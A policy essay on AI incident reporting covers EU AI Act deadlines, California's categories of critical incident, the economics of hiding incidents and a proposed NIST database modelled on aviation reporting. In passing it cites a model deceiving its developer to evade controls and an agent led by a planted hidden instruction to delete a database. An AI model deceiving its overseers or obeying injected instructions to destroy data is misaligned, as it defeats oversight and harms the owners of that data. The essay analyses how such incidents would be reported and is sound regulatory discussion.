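It is doubtful whether any provider must yet report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*), and the European Commission had published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (2B Advice, *Serious AI incidents*, 2025). But on 27 July 2026 an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new date for most standalone systems is 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines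 Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

Developers of the most powerful models have no such delay. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission would have had little need to ask for the number if the companies' reports had given a full picture. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the strictest duties rely on what developers say about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those claims.

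California counts four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with a model's weights, or stealing them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

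New York's amended law uses similar categories. CSIS reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also sets a 72-hour deadline.

The deletion of one company's records would not count in California or New York. In the EU, it would count only if the agent or its underlying model was subject to one of the two duties and regulators considered the lost data serious harm to property. These laws would therefore miss most of the events an insurer or an exchange would want to cover.

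The penalties may also be too small to deter hiding. Suppose a leading developer would lose $100 million if the public learned of an incident, and has no insurance for that loss. If the penalty for hiding it is $1 million, hiding costs less on average than disclosing unless the chance of exposure is above 99%. The EU's maximum penalty for powerful models is $300 million for a developer with $10 billion of turnover. With that penalty, hiding costs more on average once the chance of exposure passes 25%.

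Confidentiality can encourage reporting more than a modest fine does. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and publishes only anonymous summaries. If hiding an incident gave the same developer a 20% chance of losing $100 million and paying a $1 million fine, hiding would cost it $20.2 million on average. The developer would do better to tell the regulator in confidence if that cost only $10 million in extra scrutiny. But customers would still not know which developer had the problem, and the report could not be used to settle a contract on that developer's incidents.

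### A federal database in two parts

CSIS proposes a national database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that combines voluntary and mandatory reporting. Companies could report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. Reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be mandatory. Congress would probably have to pass a law to require these reports, and the law could also set a deadline for them and keep them out of lawsuits.

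The voluntary part copies the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for American aviation regulators since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, mostly about events that regulators would not otherwise have seen. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes when it is safe to. However, pilots who report near misses are usually protecting their licences. A promise of leniency from regulators gives AI developers less reason to report, because they mainly fear losing customers.

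The proposal has support from people who disagree about insurance. A group that included insurers, brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI recommended a voluntary database in July 2026. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want regulators to require standardised incident data. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods earlier suggested a similar bargain for hacked companies that would protect the investigation itself from lawsuits but require the company to disclose specific technical evidence. This bargain would suit AI incidents well, because it would remove companies' reason to avoid writing a report.

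CSIS is too confident that AI incident reports would be of little use to attackers. Its example is a system that invents a medical code, and an attacker would learn nothing from a report of that. But a report that reproduced the hidden instruction that made an agent delete a database would let others repeat the attack. NIST could publish the cause and the amount of damage immediately, and withhold the instruction's wording until the developer had fixed the flaw.

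The database would also need a rule for people who cause incidents on purpose. The aviation system does not protect people who report their own crimes or accidents. Without a similar exception, a trader could plant an instruction, collect on the deletion, then report it and use the report as a defence.
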